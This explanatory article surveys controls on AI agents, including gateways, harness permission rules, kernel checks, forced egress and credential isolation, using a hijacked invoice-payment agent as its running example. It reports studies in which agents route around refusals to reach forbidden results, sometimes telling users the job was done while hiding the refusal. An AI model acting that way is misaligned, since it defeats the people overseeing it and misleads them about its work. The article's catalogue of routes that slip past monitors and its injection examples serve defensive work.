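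An operator can also limit things other than calls. Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for changes, model use and spending, along with a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated failures or refusals and hands the problem to a person. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program when the real fault is in a database the program depends on. Nobody is attacking and the rules allow each restart, but the repeated restarts make the outage worse.

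Copies of an agent should share their limits. If the office ran ten copies, each with its own bucket, they could make 700 payments in an hour.

### Inspecting the result

Checking a call's result can protect the next step, because the model reads whatever the gateway returns, but it cannot undo a payment the call has already made. Microsoft's toolkit checks results for hidden instructions and signs of data theft. Podala Narasimha's gateway can also limit the size of results, remove formatting that attackers use to hide instructions, and label where the text came from so that the harness can present it as quoted material.

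Podala Narasimha calls these measures hygiene and expects some injections to get through. The bank's reply is easy to check because it should contain only a few known fields. The spreadsheet is harder to check because suppliers' notes are free text and the fraudster's line looks much like the others.

The gateway's record of a decision may also differ from what happened. Microsoft warns that its toolkit does not verify whether an allowed action succeeded in the outside world. The company still has to check with the bank to find out whether Harlow Paper has received its money.

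### Permitted calls that are harmful together

The checks described so far mostly judge one call at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of allowed calls. Microsoft gives an example that its toolkit would not catch. An agent allowed to read a customer database and post in Slack, a workplace chat service, could post the customer list in a public channel.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the office agent's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all pass inspection. The problem is the data the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

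The monitor keeps a history for every file. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records that the file may contain something from each source the agent used to make it. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares this history with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

The researchers tested two small open models on 120 malicious runs each. Blocking every action that the check marked as a violation or "unknown" cut the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The check added a median of 24 milliseconds. But it needs a full record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected 51 of 80 violations of this kind instead of 69, and so many checks returned "unknown" that agents finished only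 76.7% of harmless runs.

People struggle with these cases as well. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps let through 32.5%. A third group, who saw the same facts arranged into a statement of what the file was made from and where it would go, let through 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from showing these details, and with 20 people per version, the further drop from rearranging them could be chance.

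Information-flow designs build this kind of tracking into the agent. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a planning model decides the steps from the user's request and never reads untrusted content. A second model reads that content but cannot call tools. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and what the rules allow the agent to do with it.

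In the invoice job, the fraudster's line could change the account number that the reading model returns, but it could not add a step to the plan. The interpreter would also record that the number came from the spreadsheet, and a rule could block payments to accounts from that source. Podala Narasimha considers this separation the strongest available defence against injected instructions. It makes the agent less flexible, because a task is hard to plan in advance when the agent has to read an email to find out what to do next.

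Progent (Shi et al., 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments to permit only the calls that the current task needs. It uses a logic solver to check whether a change to the rules would permit more calls or fewer. Such rules could restrict the agent to the auditor's address, but on their own they would not show that `report.csv` contained the full invoice rows.

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to let the agent change its plan while tracking where arguments come from. For each call, their system fills in a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A model supplies the facts that require reading text, and the system then applies fixed rules to make the decision.

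Another model drafts those rules in advance. A solver searches for a combination of facts that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids, and the rules go into use only if it finds none. This proves that the rules meet the requirement, but the facts they are applied to can still be wrong. If a model wrongly records that the fraudster's account number came from the user, the rules may let the payment through.

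The researchers compared ActGov with CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties. They split each benchmark's attacks in half, developed ActGov's rules on one half over ten rounds with GPT-5.5 and human review, and tested every system on the other half. The results below are for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of four models in the study. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

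| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, only about 24 of 280 attacks succeeded even without a defence. ActGov cut that to 2, but it also cut completed tasks from 46 of 60 to 36. A company might accept that trade-off for payments but not for sorting email. On AgentDojo, agents completed more tasks with Progent than with ActGov, and Progent let through only a few attacks.

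The comparison probably overstates ActGov's advantage. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves and had to adapt CaMeL to the tests, so its scores of zero on AgentDyn may partly result from the adaptation. ActGov also used rules developed on the same benchmark it was tested on. When they applied the rules from one benchmark to the other, no attack succeeded, but completed tasks fell to 10.0% on AgentDyn and 22.4% on AgentDojo. A company that wanted ActGov's results would have to develop rules for its own tools and tasks.

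### Running the request that the gateway checked

All these checks assume that the server executes the same request the gateway inspected. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three ways that assumption failed in agentgateway, an open-source gateway that Podala Narasimha suggests for the Kubernetes design.

One fault in agentgateway was that, to save memory, it applied its rules to only the first part of a large request but forwarded all of it. An attacker could therefore get a forbidden value, such as a known fraudster's account number, past the rules by putting enough padding in front of it.

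Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole request produces an error if the request is too long. But if the rule is written to deny requests, the error does not block the request. The documentation therefore recommends rules that state the conditions a request must meet, because a request that causes an error then fails to meet them.

Another fault arose when the gateway converted an MCP call into an ordinary web request. Tool arguments could end up in other parts of the request, including the path and headers, so a specially written invoice number might have sent the request to a different function of the bank's service. An earlier investigation had found this fault in agentgateway and three other projects. Agentgateway now encodes the values so that each stays in its own field.

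The last fault let an agent open a session with a restricted server and reuse the session number on a route with looser rules. The gateway applied the looser rules but sent the call to the restricted server. Agentgateway now compares the two servers and rejects a mismatch. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, so this fault cannot occur there, but the other two still can.

A gateway can avoid most such mismatches by building the outgoing request from the values it checked and refusing any request it could not read in full. The tool's design also affects what the gateway can check. The call to `pay_supplier` includes the account number, so the gateway can check where the money will go, provided the server pays that account and no other. If the tool took only a supplier's name and looked up the account later, someone could change the supplier's record after the check and redirect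 the money without altering the request.

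## How much of what agents do passes through the checks?

The invoice policy works because the agent requests each payment through `pay_supplier`, with the account number in the call. The agent may have other ways to pay Harlow Paper. If it connects directly to the bank's service, the gateway receives no request. If it runs `python3 pay_batch.py` with a code-running tool behind the gateway, the gateway receives a request, but the account number is inside the script, so the policy cannot check it against the approved list.

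Estimating coverage well requires knowing where the check runs, which tools agents use, and whether a request shows what will happen. If the estimate were based only on whether actions reach a check, the script would count as covered.

### Fifteen routes to an action

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and works out which of them a control can check under eight arrangements. One arrangement has no check. Three use a gateway. Of these, one handles only tool servers reached over the web, another adds forced egress, and another also carries the traffic of tool servers on the agent's own machine. Three put the check in the harness, as built-in permission rules, as those rules combined with a gateway, or as a policy engine. The last puts it in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which a program has to go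 through whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network.

The three harness arrangements have the same results on every route, so they share a column below. "Blocked" means forced egress stops the action without comparing it with a policy. "Depends" means the result varies with how the operator connects the parts.

| Route | Gateway for web tool servers | Gateway for all tool servers, with forced egress | Harness | Kernel, in principle |
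|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool server over the web | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine (two routes) | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Command that finishes during the tool call | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Program that keeps running in the background | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
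| Job handed to a scheduler | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| File or network operation by a built-in tool | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Function that changes only the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| Direct network connection | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Connection through a local helper program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
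| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Other protocol request, such as reading a document | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

The plain gateway checks one of the 15 routes. Forced egress blocks direct network connections but does not let the gateway check additional routes. Sending local tool traffic through the gateway as well brings the total to three. The harness can check five routes, and the kernel can check 13.

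Five routes bypass every check above the kernel: operations by built-in tools, connections through a local helper, background programs, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server to the harness. An agent could, for example, have the computer's scheduler run a payment script at midnight. The harness could check the command that creates the job, but the script would start hours later with no new tool call. Adding a gateway to a harness that already has permission rules gives the company more detail about calls to tool servers, but neither the gateway nor the rules cover these five routes.

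Most of the table comes from reasoning about the designs rather than measurement, and some entries are open to question. The paper's example of built-in tools is the set that Claude Code uses to read, write and edit files. The model still requests each edit through a tool call, so the harness can refuse it. The harness misses anything else the tool's code does along the way. The harness column also has two odd entries. A gateway on its own might catch a tool that calls another tool server, or a request to read a document, yet Toyoda and colleagues mark both as missed when a gateway works alongside the harness's permission rules.

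The figure of 13 routes out of 15 counts each route once, though an agent may use one a thousand times and another never, so it doesn't mean 87% of what agents do. The researchers settled on 15 routes in discussion with two AI models, and another team might merge some or split others.

The researchers also sorted existing products by where their checks run, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and 12 of them were listed without forced egress, the arrangement with the least coverage. The researchers found only one product to test that runs its checks in the kernel. The situation for gateways is slightly better than it looks, because forced egress is a rule in the customer's network that a company can add without changing its gateway.

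### What the tests measured

To test part of the table, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 scripted actions under each arrangement. The actions covered only four routes: calls to tool servers over the web, calls to tool servers on the same machine, operations by built-in tools, and direct network connections. The harness replayed the same requests every time without a model, so differences in the results came from the checks.

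Most runs used Pi, a small open-source harness, with the gateway from Microsoft's toolkit. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its record with the log of the product they were testing. The comparison would reveal, for example, a file that changed even though the gateway had logged a refusal. Before each run, the researchers sent an action that the policy had to refuse, to check that the rules were working. A gateway can start up before its rules take effect, and any actions it let through in that time would have looked like gaps in coverage.

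Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened network connections. With both the harness's permission rules and a gateway in place, every tool call received a decision, but the other eight actions all took effect without one. Adding forced egress to a plain gateway blocked the two direct network actions.

The kernel product, a research system called ActPlane, made a decision on seven of the eight other actions and stopped one of them by killing a program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it did not monitor. Tool calls do pass through the kernel as data, but a kernel check can act on them only if its developers attach it at the right points. On these counts, the harness and ActPlane together would have reached 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run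 them together. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they mention, which would matter to a company whose machines run different versions.

These tests leave out the route that coding agents use most, which is commands that the harness runs in a shell as part of a tool call. The paper lists this route among the 11 it did not test.

"Checked" also means only that an action reached a point where a policy could apply, not that the policy made the right decision. A gateway with a rule that allows everything would score the same as one running `payments-v7`. The researchers did not test the products against attacks.

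### What the request shows

A check in the kernel covers the most routes but receives the least meaningful information. If the office agent pays Harlow Paper with a script, the kernel's record might show that a Python program connected to the bank's address and sent data. It would not normally show the amount, the account number, which agent was responsible, or which tool call started the program. The record also includes every unrelated program on the machine.

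The harness has access to the task and the tool call, but not to everything that the call sets off. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, give the example of a tool called `validate_patch`, which is described as checking that a proposed code change is in the right format. It does, but it also silently deletes a file that holds the system's group passwords. The call looks harmless and the result contains only the expected message. Three of the defences they tested allowed the call. Another avoided the harm only because it blocked 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never got as far as using the tool. A fifth monitored events on the machine and correctly identified the deletion, but it killed the program only after the file was gone.

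Enforcing the rules that people write for agents often requires both kinds of information. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents, such as "never push to main directly". They judged that a kernel check could enforce 45% of the rules, though about a third of those would require it to remember earlier events. For example, a check on "run the tests before committing" needs a record of whether the tests have run. Another 38% depended on file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect. The remaining 17% covered things like explaining one's reasoning, which leave no trace for the kernel to check.

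These are programmers' rules, and a payments department would have a different mix. But the office agent's most important rules, on amounts and account numbers, also depend on content.

The same study found that 74% of the rules about actions on the system did not name the exact commands or files they covered. If a rule mentions "the tests", for example, someone has to work out which command that means in a given project. ActPlane leaves this to the agent, which has already read the project. A hijacked agent might write useless rules, so ActPlane does not let the agent weaken any rule loaded before the agent started. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules prepared in advance prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them.

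AgentBouncer combines the two kinds of information. It pauses a program's requests to the kernel. If no fixed rule or earlier decision covers a request, it has an AI model judge whether the request is necessary and safe. The model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for making the call. In the `validate_patch` example, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its work.

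Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks against software agents. It reduced the number that succeeded from 338 with no defence to 36. It added an average of 47 seconds to each harmless task, and agents completed about as many of those tasks as before. This is good evidence that a check can recover much of an action's meaning below the level of tool calls, at least for files and programs on one machine. It is weaker evidence for payments, because a transfer to a fraudster and a transfer to a supplier may both be requests to the same bank.

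An action can also change after the check. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) counts five steps between the model's request and the program that carries it out, including the harness, an interpreter and the operating system. A step that changes the request can hide any later changes. The harness may therefore approve one command and log it correctly while a slightly different one runs.

### What coding agents use

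The best public counts of real tool use come from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from developers who had installed software that records their sessions and publishes them with their code. The data first came out in April 2026. The table below uses the September version, which covers nearly 18,000 sessions in 707 public projects.

| Kind of tool call | Calls | Share |
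|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 916,444 | 45.9% |
| Reading, editing and writing files | 619,913 | 31.0% |
| Searching files | 167,695 | 8.4% |
| Starting and managing other agents and tasks | 113,675 | 5.7% |
| Tools from MCP servers that the user installed | 27,327 | 1.4% |
| Fetching web pages and searching the web | 6,979 | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 144,525 | 7.2% |
| Total | 1,996,558 | 100% |

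An MCP gateway in front of these agents would have received at most 1.4% of their calls, and fewer if some of the MCP servers ran on the developer's own machine and nobody had rerouted their traffic through the gateway. The agents ran 31,556 shell commands that use the network, such as `curl` and `ssh`, which is more than the number of MCP calls they made.

The harness is in a much better position to check calls, because agents made all two million through one, and it could in principle have refused any of them. Shell commands are harder to check. Many are easy to understand, such as those that list the files in a folder, but about 117,000 ran build tools and interpreters such as `python`, `npm` and `make`, which carry out instructions stored elsewhere. The text of such a command may give little idea of what it will do. Agents also passed work to other agents in 48% of Claude Code sessions,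 and whether a check applies to that work depends on how the harness is set up.

The developers in SWE-chat are not typical. They adopted a new tool early and chose to publish their sessions. The data includes no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from a single project, run by the company that makes the logging tool. A company that connects its agents to internal databases through MCP might have a much higher share of MCP calls.

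A second collection shows a similar reliance on the shell. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Running commands was the most common use of tools in both. In each, three tools made up most of the calls, over 80% in Claude Code and 95% in Codex, and none of these tools used MCP. One of Codex's three sends input to a program that is already running, often just to wait for it or interrupt it. To interpret that input, a check would have to track which program was receiving it.

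The share of calls is a poor measure of risk. An agent may read hundreds of files without doing any harm and then delete a database with one MCP call. If a company's most dangerous tools are all behind its gateway, 1.4% of calls could include most of the calls it worries about. That holds only if the agent has no other way to do what those tools do.

### When an agent has two ways to do a job

Agents often ignore a tool server when they also have a shell. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, while comparing the cost of MCP with that of ordinary commands. They gave agents a shell and a small software job on GitHub. In 21 runs, they also attached GitHub's official MCP server and confirmed that it was connected.

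The agent used only the MCP tools in six runs and completed the job in the shell, without calling any MCP tools, in another six. Other runs mixed the two, and in four runs the agent contacted GitHub's web service directly. Telling the agent in the prompt which interface to use made little difference.

These agents had several ways to do the job and picked one, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid oversight. One explanation Alier Forment and colleagues discuss is that models have seen far more shell commands than MCP calls in their training data. Either way, a gateway's operator sees a connected server and no activity in the log while the agent changes the project by another route.

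The researchers then moved to a private project, gave the MCP server its own credentials and removed GitHub credentials from the shell. Of the 17 runs with recorded tool calls, 11 used only MCP tools, three also used shell commands, one also used a note-keeping tool, and two still made no MCP calls. The share of runs that used only MCP tools rose from 29% to 65%, but the project and the mix of runs also changed, which may explain some of the rise.

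For oversight, it matters more that a shell without credentials cannot change a private project, however many commands the agent tries.

The main experiment also included two small harnesses, Pi and Tau, that cannot use MCP. They completed all eight of their runs with ordinary commands. A company that watches only its MCP servers would have had no record of that work. However, the experiment used only one kind of job, on a service with a good command-line program. Agents may depend more on MCP where no such program exists.

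### Office work through a code tool

Agents that do office work might use more specific tools, such as ones for sending email or reading a spreadsheet. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting in simulated workplaces with hundreds of files. The agents had separate MCP servers for email, chat, calendars, documents, PDFs and spreadsheets, and another for running code.

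The researchers counted 8,700 calls by one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 180 runs. Of these, 7,625 (87.6%) were for code execution, while only 260 went to the spreadsheet server and 66 to the email server. The model often wrote Python to search files and read spreadsheets, even though it had tools for both.

All of these calls went through MCP, so a gateway could have received every one. But seven out of eight would have contained code or a command to run code, and the study does not count what happened inside those calls. One call might read a single file or a hundred.

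In one of the study's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 5 to run a "prepared task helper" for a legal analysis. The helper was a compiled Python file, which a person or a filter cannot read as ordinary text. When Opus ran it, the helper posted an attacker's link in a chat channel and printed a message saying it was unavailable. Opus wrongly concluded that the helper had done nothing. A gateway would have received a routine request to run a Python file. It might also have caught the chat message, but only if the operator had routed the code environment's connections through it.

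These figures come from a single model, and every run contained an attack, which may have changed what the model did. The agent also had a powerful code tool, and without it would have had to use its other tools. Still, the result suggests that heavy use of code is not limited to programmers' agents.

### Browsers and whole computers

Browser use is harder to measure. None of guardscope's 15 routes is specific to browsers or to agents that control a whole screen, and SWE-chat has no separate category for either. An agent can also control a browser in more than one way. Alier Forment and colleagues point out that Playwright, a program for controlling browsers, offers much the same operations through an MCP server and through ordinary commands. A gateway could receive the clicks made through the MCP server but not those made through ordinary commands.

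Even when a check receives a click, it may not be able to determine what the click does. The request might be to press a button marked "Confirm" or, if the agent controls the whole screen, to click at a position such as 640, 412. If that click sends £1,840 to a new account, the check can detect this only if it has the page as it was at that moment and some way to interpret it. The harness usually has a screenshot or the text of the page, because it has just passed one to the model, but a gateway may have neither.

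Forced egress can restrict the browser to approved websites, so the agent could not send money through a bank the company does not use. But checking a balance and making a payment both appear as encrypted traffic to the same bank, and the network rule cannot distinguish them unless the company decrypts the browser's traffic. The bank receives the payment details whichever route the agent takes, so a limit on the account would still apply.

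This gap may matter more as agents do more of their work in browsers. General-purpose tools, many of which control a browser or a computer, already make up half of measured downloads of public agent tools.

### How far coding agents represent others

Most of the evidence on real use comes from programmers, whose agents are built around a shell. Software engineering makes up about half of the tool calls on Anthropic's developer service. The other half includes customer service, sales and finance, where an agent may have no shell. Atlassian's server alone handles more than five million calls every working day, which suggests that the 1.4% in SWE-chat is a poor estimate for agents in general. No comparable public count exists for agents that work inside companies.

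For those agents, coverage depends largely on which tools the company provides. Suppose the office agent can only call `read_invoices` and `pay_supplier`, both through the gateway, and has no shell, browser or other network connection. Every payment then reaches the gateway with the amount and account number in the call. If the company later adds a code tool so that the agent can reconcile spreadsheets, the gateway may still receive every call, but most of the calls could contain Python code. The payment rules will keep working only if that code cannot reach the bank directly.

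## Who can avoid the checks, and what makes that harder?

The office agent's code tool may be able to reach the bank by a route that `payments-v7` does not cover. An agent trying to finish its job may find that route by accident, or a user may open it to save time. A fraudster has to trick an agent that already has access. A criminal who runs their own agent can leave out the gateway altogether.

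### An agent that takes whichever route works

Agents often respond to an error by trying something else, and a refusal looks much like an error. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examined three agent products and found that all three pass refusals and errors to the model as ordinary text in the same form. The researchers then tested nine small, inexpensive models on 43 simulated tasks in which a policy blocked one tool but another could produce the same result. In one task, the agent was asked to pay $48,500 without the second approval that the company required.

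The models produced the forbidden result in 3% to 30% of runs, depending on the model, even though nobody attacked the agents and the refusals gave a policy as the reason. Developers often write error messages that suggest another tool. When the researchers added one such suggestion to the refusal, seven of the nine models produced the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. In a test with real software, one model did so in nine out of ten runs, and each time it told the user the job was done and did not mention the refusal.

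The company running the harness can fix much of this. On four of the models, removing the suggestions from refusals cut the rate for high-risk tasks from 63% to 18%. The rate fell to zero when the harness also recorded the forbidden result and blocked any later call that would produce it. Agents still recovered from genuine technical faults about as often as before. Reaching zero depends on the harness detecting the forbidden result, which is easier in a simulation than in a real office. For the invoice agent, the harness would have to block payments to unlisted accounts through any tool, and a script could still hide the account number.

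More capable models also look for other routes when one fails. Anthropic reports that when an upload to one of its internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a page of written rules with a gate that blocks forbidden requests to a service. With the gate running, coding agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, twice despite having the written rules, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, agents with the written rules always had the gate as well when they used the service, so the experiment cannot show how much the rules alone would have helped there.

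One of Dhuri's agents also found an access token in the project's files. In all five runs without the written rules, the token reached the service even though the gate was running. Filtering particular requests is weak protection when someone has left a working key where the agent can read it.

### A user or employer who switches the checks off

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026, just before it made auto mode the default on most plans, so the share may have fallen since.

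Most of these users probably just want to get on with their work. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. People have less reason to avoid a check that interrupts them less often. Auto mode also ignores any user-written rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run without review.

An employer can go further and lock the settings. In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings override a user's own, with a few exceptions where the user's setting is stricter, according to Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can use managed settings to forbid the bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*.

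The security of Claude Code's server-managed settings depends on how well the employer controls the computer. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* describes them as "a client-side control" and warns that on an unmanaged device, a user with administrator rights can alter the program itself. During the beta, the settings were also unavailable to customers who reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover an employee who installs a different harness.

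Employees can also connect tools that nobody has approved. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind its gateway and watches for servers that make outgoing connections they shouldn't. Such a policy can cut an unapproved tool off from the company's systems, but it does little about an accountant who copies invoices to a personal laptop and uses an agent there.

### An outsider who plants instructions or changes a tool

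The fraudster who wrote an instruction in the invoice spreadsheet has no access to the gateway or the bank, so the attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the checks then allow the payment.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks of this kind, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models also resisted almost all the attacks with the checks bypassed, when the average success rate was 0.09%, so the result is little evidence of how much the checks help. Automatic review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its review system.

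Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a more informative test of Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo kept back.

An outsider can also wait until a company has approved a tool and then change it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this "rug pull" as one of 38 threats to MCP systems. The vendor of a payment tool, or someone who has broken into the vendor's systems, might rewrite the tool's description to require the company's full supplier list with each payment. The model reads the new description the next time it loads the tool, and every call it makes may look valid.

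The change would not show up in the public MCP registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compared successive versions of 8,900 servers, notes that the registry keeps versions of a server's general description, package names and web addresses, but not of its tool definitions.

Even the general descriptions change unevenly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of 19,099 servers had their descriptions rewritten in that time, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The 89-day study found that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many of the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and rechecking all servers regularly.

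A gateway can use a fingerprint to tie an approval to the tool definitions that were approved. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* describes a gateway that puts a server's tool names, descriptions and argument schemas into a standard order, then computes and stores a hash of them. The gateway computes the hash again when the server reconnects or updates, and keeps the tools available if it hasn't changed. Otherwise, the gateway holds the update while a program separates cosmetic changes from substantial ones. A person reviews only the substantial changes, which limits approval fatigue.

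That sorting step needs care because the model treats a tool's description as guidance. A change of wording that looks cosmetic to a program could change what the agent does, so a company should probably have a person read every change to `pay_supplier`. InfoQ also notes that the MCP specification does not cover fingerprinting, so companies have to add it themselves.

The fingerprint covers the tool's definition but not its code. The tool's supplier could change where `pay_supplier` sends money without changing its definition. If the server runs on the company's own machines, the company can fingerprint the code package too. If the server is remote, the company can only test how the tool behaves.

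*ProbeID* (2026) sends tools the same test requests over time and compares the answers. In a trial on 16 tasks, this kind of check cut the share of calls corrupted by a malicious change from 6.3% to 1.7%. But harmless tools change their answers too. Over 77 days, seven tools gave different answers although no server's recorded version had changed. One of them reports current conditions, so its answers should change. Payment tools are even more awkward to test, because a realistic test has to move some money.

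### An operator with a private harness

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who runs such a model in their own harness faces no gateway, locked setting or approval prompt unless they add one.

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker who came close to this. The hacker used a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness with no built-in safety layer. In the session Unit 42 recovered, the agent chose targets and tried to break into them after a single instruction. It failed because the targets required a login or did not have the settings the attacks needed. The hacker took data from three organisations through manual attacks.

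The hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI's safeguards did refuse some requests, and OpenAI disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids that control too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that after releasing a model, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

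AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of them, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The agent's attempted break-ins in the DeepSeek case failed, but in November Unit 42 reported that attackers had used another open-source agent framework, Cairn, to breach semiconductor, defence and civil-society targets.

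A hostile user can delete any check that comes with an open-source framework. Only the companies whose services the agent relies on, and the targets themselves, can then obstruct the user.

### If only the gateway holds the payment key

Credential isolation means keeping keys and passwords out of the agent's reach. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that works this way. The agent sends its request with a gateway key, which outside services do not accept. If the policy allows the call, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request.

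Suppose the fraudster's line has persuaded the office agent to pay £1,840 to the new account. The outcome depends on where the company keeps the bank's key:

| What the agent tries | Key on the agent's machine | Key only at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `pay_supplier` | Gateway refuses: account not on the list | Gateway refuses: account not on the list |
| Contacts the bank directly from a script | Bank pays | Bank refuses: no valid key |
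| Uses a browser where the accountant is logged in | Bank pays | Bank pays |

In the middle row, avoiding the gateway doesn't help the agent once the key has moved. The script may run without errors and never send the gateway a request, but no money leaves the account. The company doesn't have to predict how the script will work or inspect its code. For the same reason, removing GitHub credentials from the shell mattered more in the earlier MCP experiment than telling agents which interface to use.

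Credential isolation works only if the agent has no other credential that the bank accepts, as the browser row shows. An old key could still be in a forgotten file, so the company should cancel it when it moves to the gateway. The gateway key needs limits too. In Tuskira's product, an administrator can tie a key to a profile, which is a set of permitted tools. If the key isn't tied to a profile, the caller can pick one, so anyone who stole the key could pick the profile that includes payments.

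The program holding the real key can also leak it. In March 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Azure MCP server that let an attacker obtain the server's own access token. InfoQ recommends restricting the addresses a server can contact and giving each token only the permissions its tool needs.

### Forced egress and its price

Forced egress can protect against actions that credential isolation does not, such as posting the supplier list on a public website, which needs no company credential. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the model and the service that looks up internet addresses. It has no direct route to the systems it manages, and the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials.

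InfoQ warns that some default Kubernetes installations accept a network policy without enforcing it. A company should therefore try a forbidden connection and confirm that it fails.

Restrictions of this kind make agents less useful, at least for programming. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without limits enforced by the operating system. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some agents kept retrying blocked actions, some looked for another route and others gave up.

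Seven of the tasks were impossible under those rules, so part of the loss was unavoidable. The strictest setting also changed three things at once, so the study cannot show how much of the loss came from the network rule. An invoice agent that contacts only a few known services would probably lose much less than a programmer's agent that regularly downloads software.

### Checks by the service that receives the action

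Besides limiting the account, the bank could refuse to pay anyone the company has not registered as a payee, and require a second person to approve each new payee. These rules would stop the £1,840 payment even if the agent tried to make it from the accountant's logged-in browser, provided the agent could not register payees or give the second approval itself.

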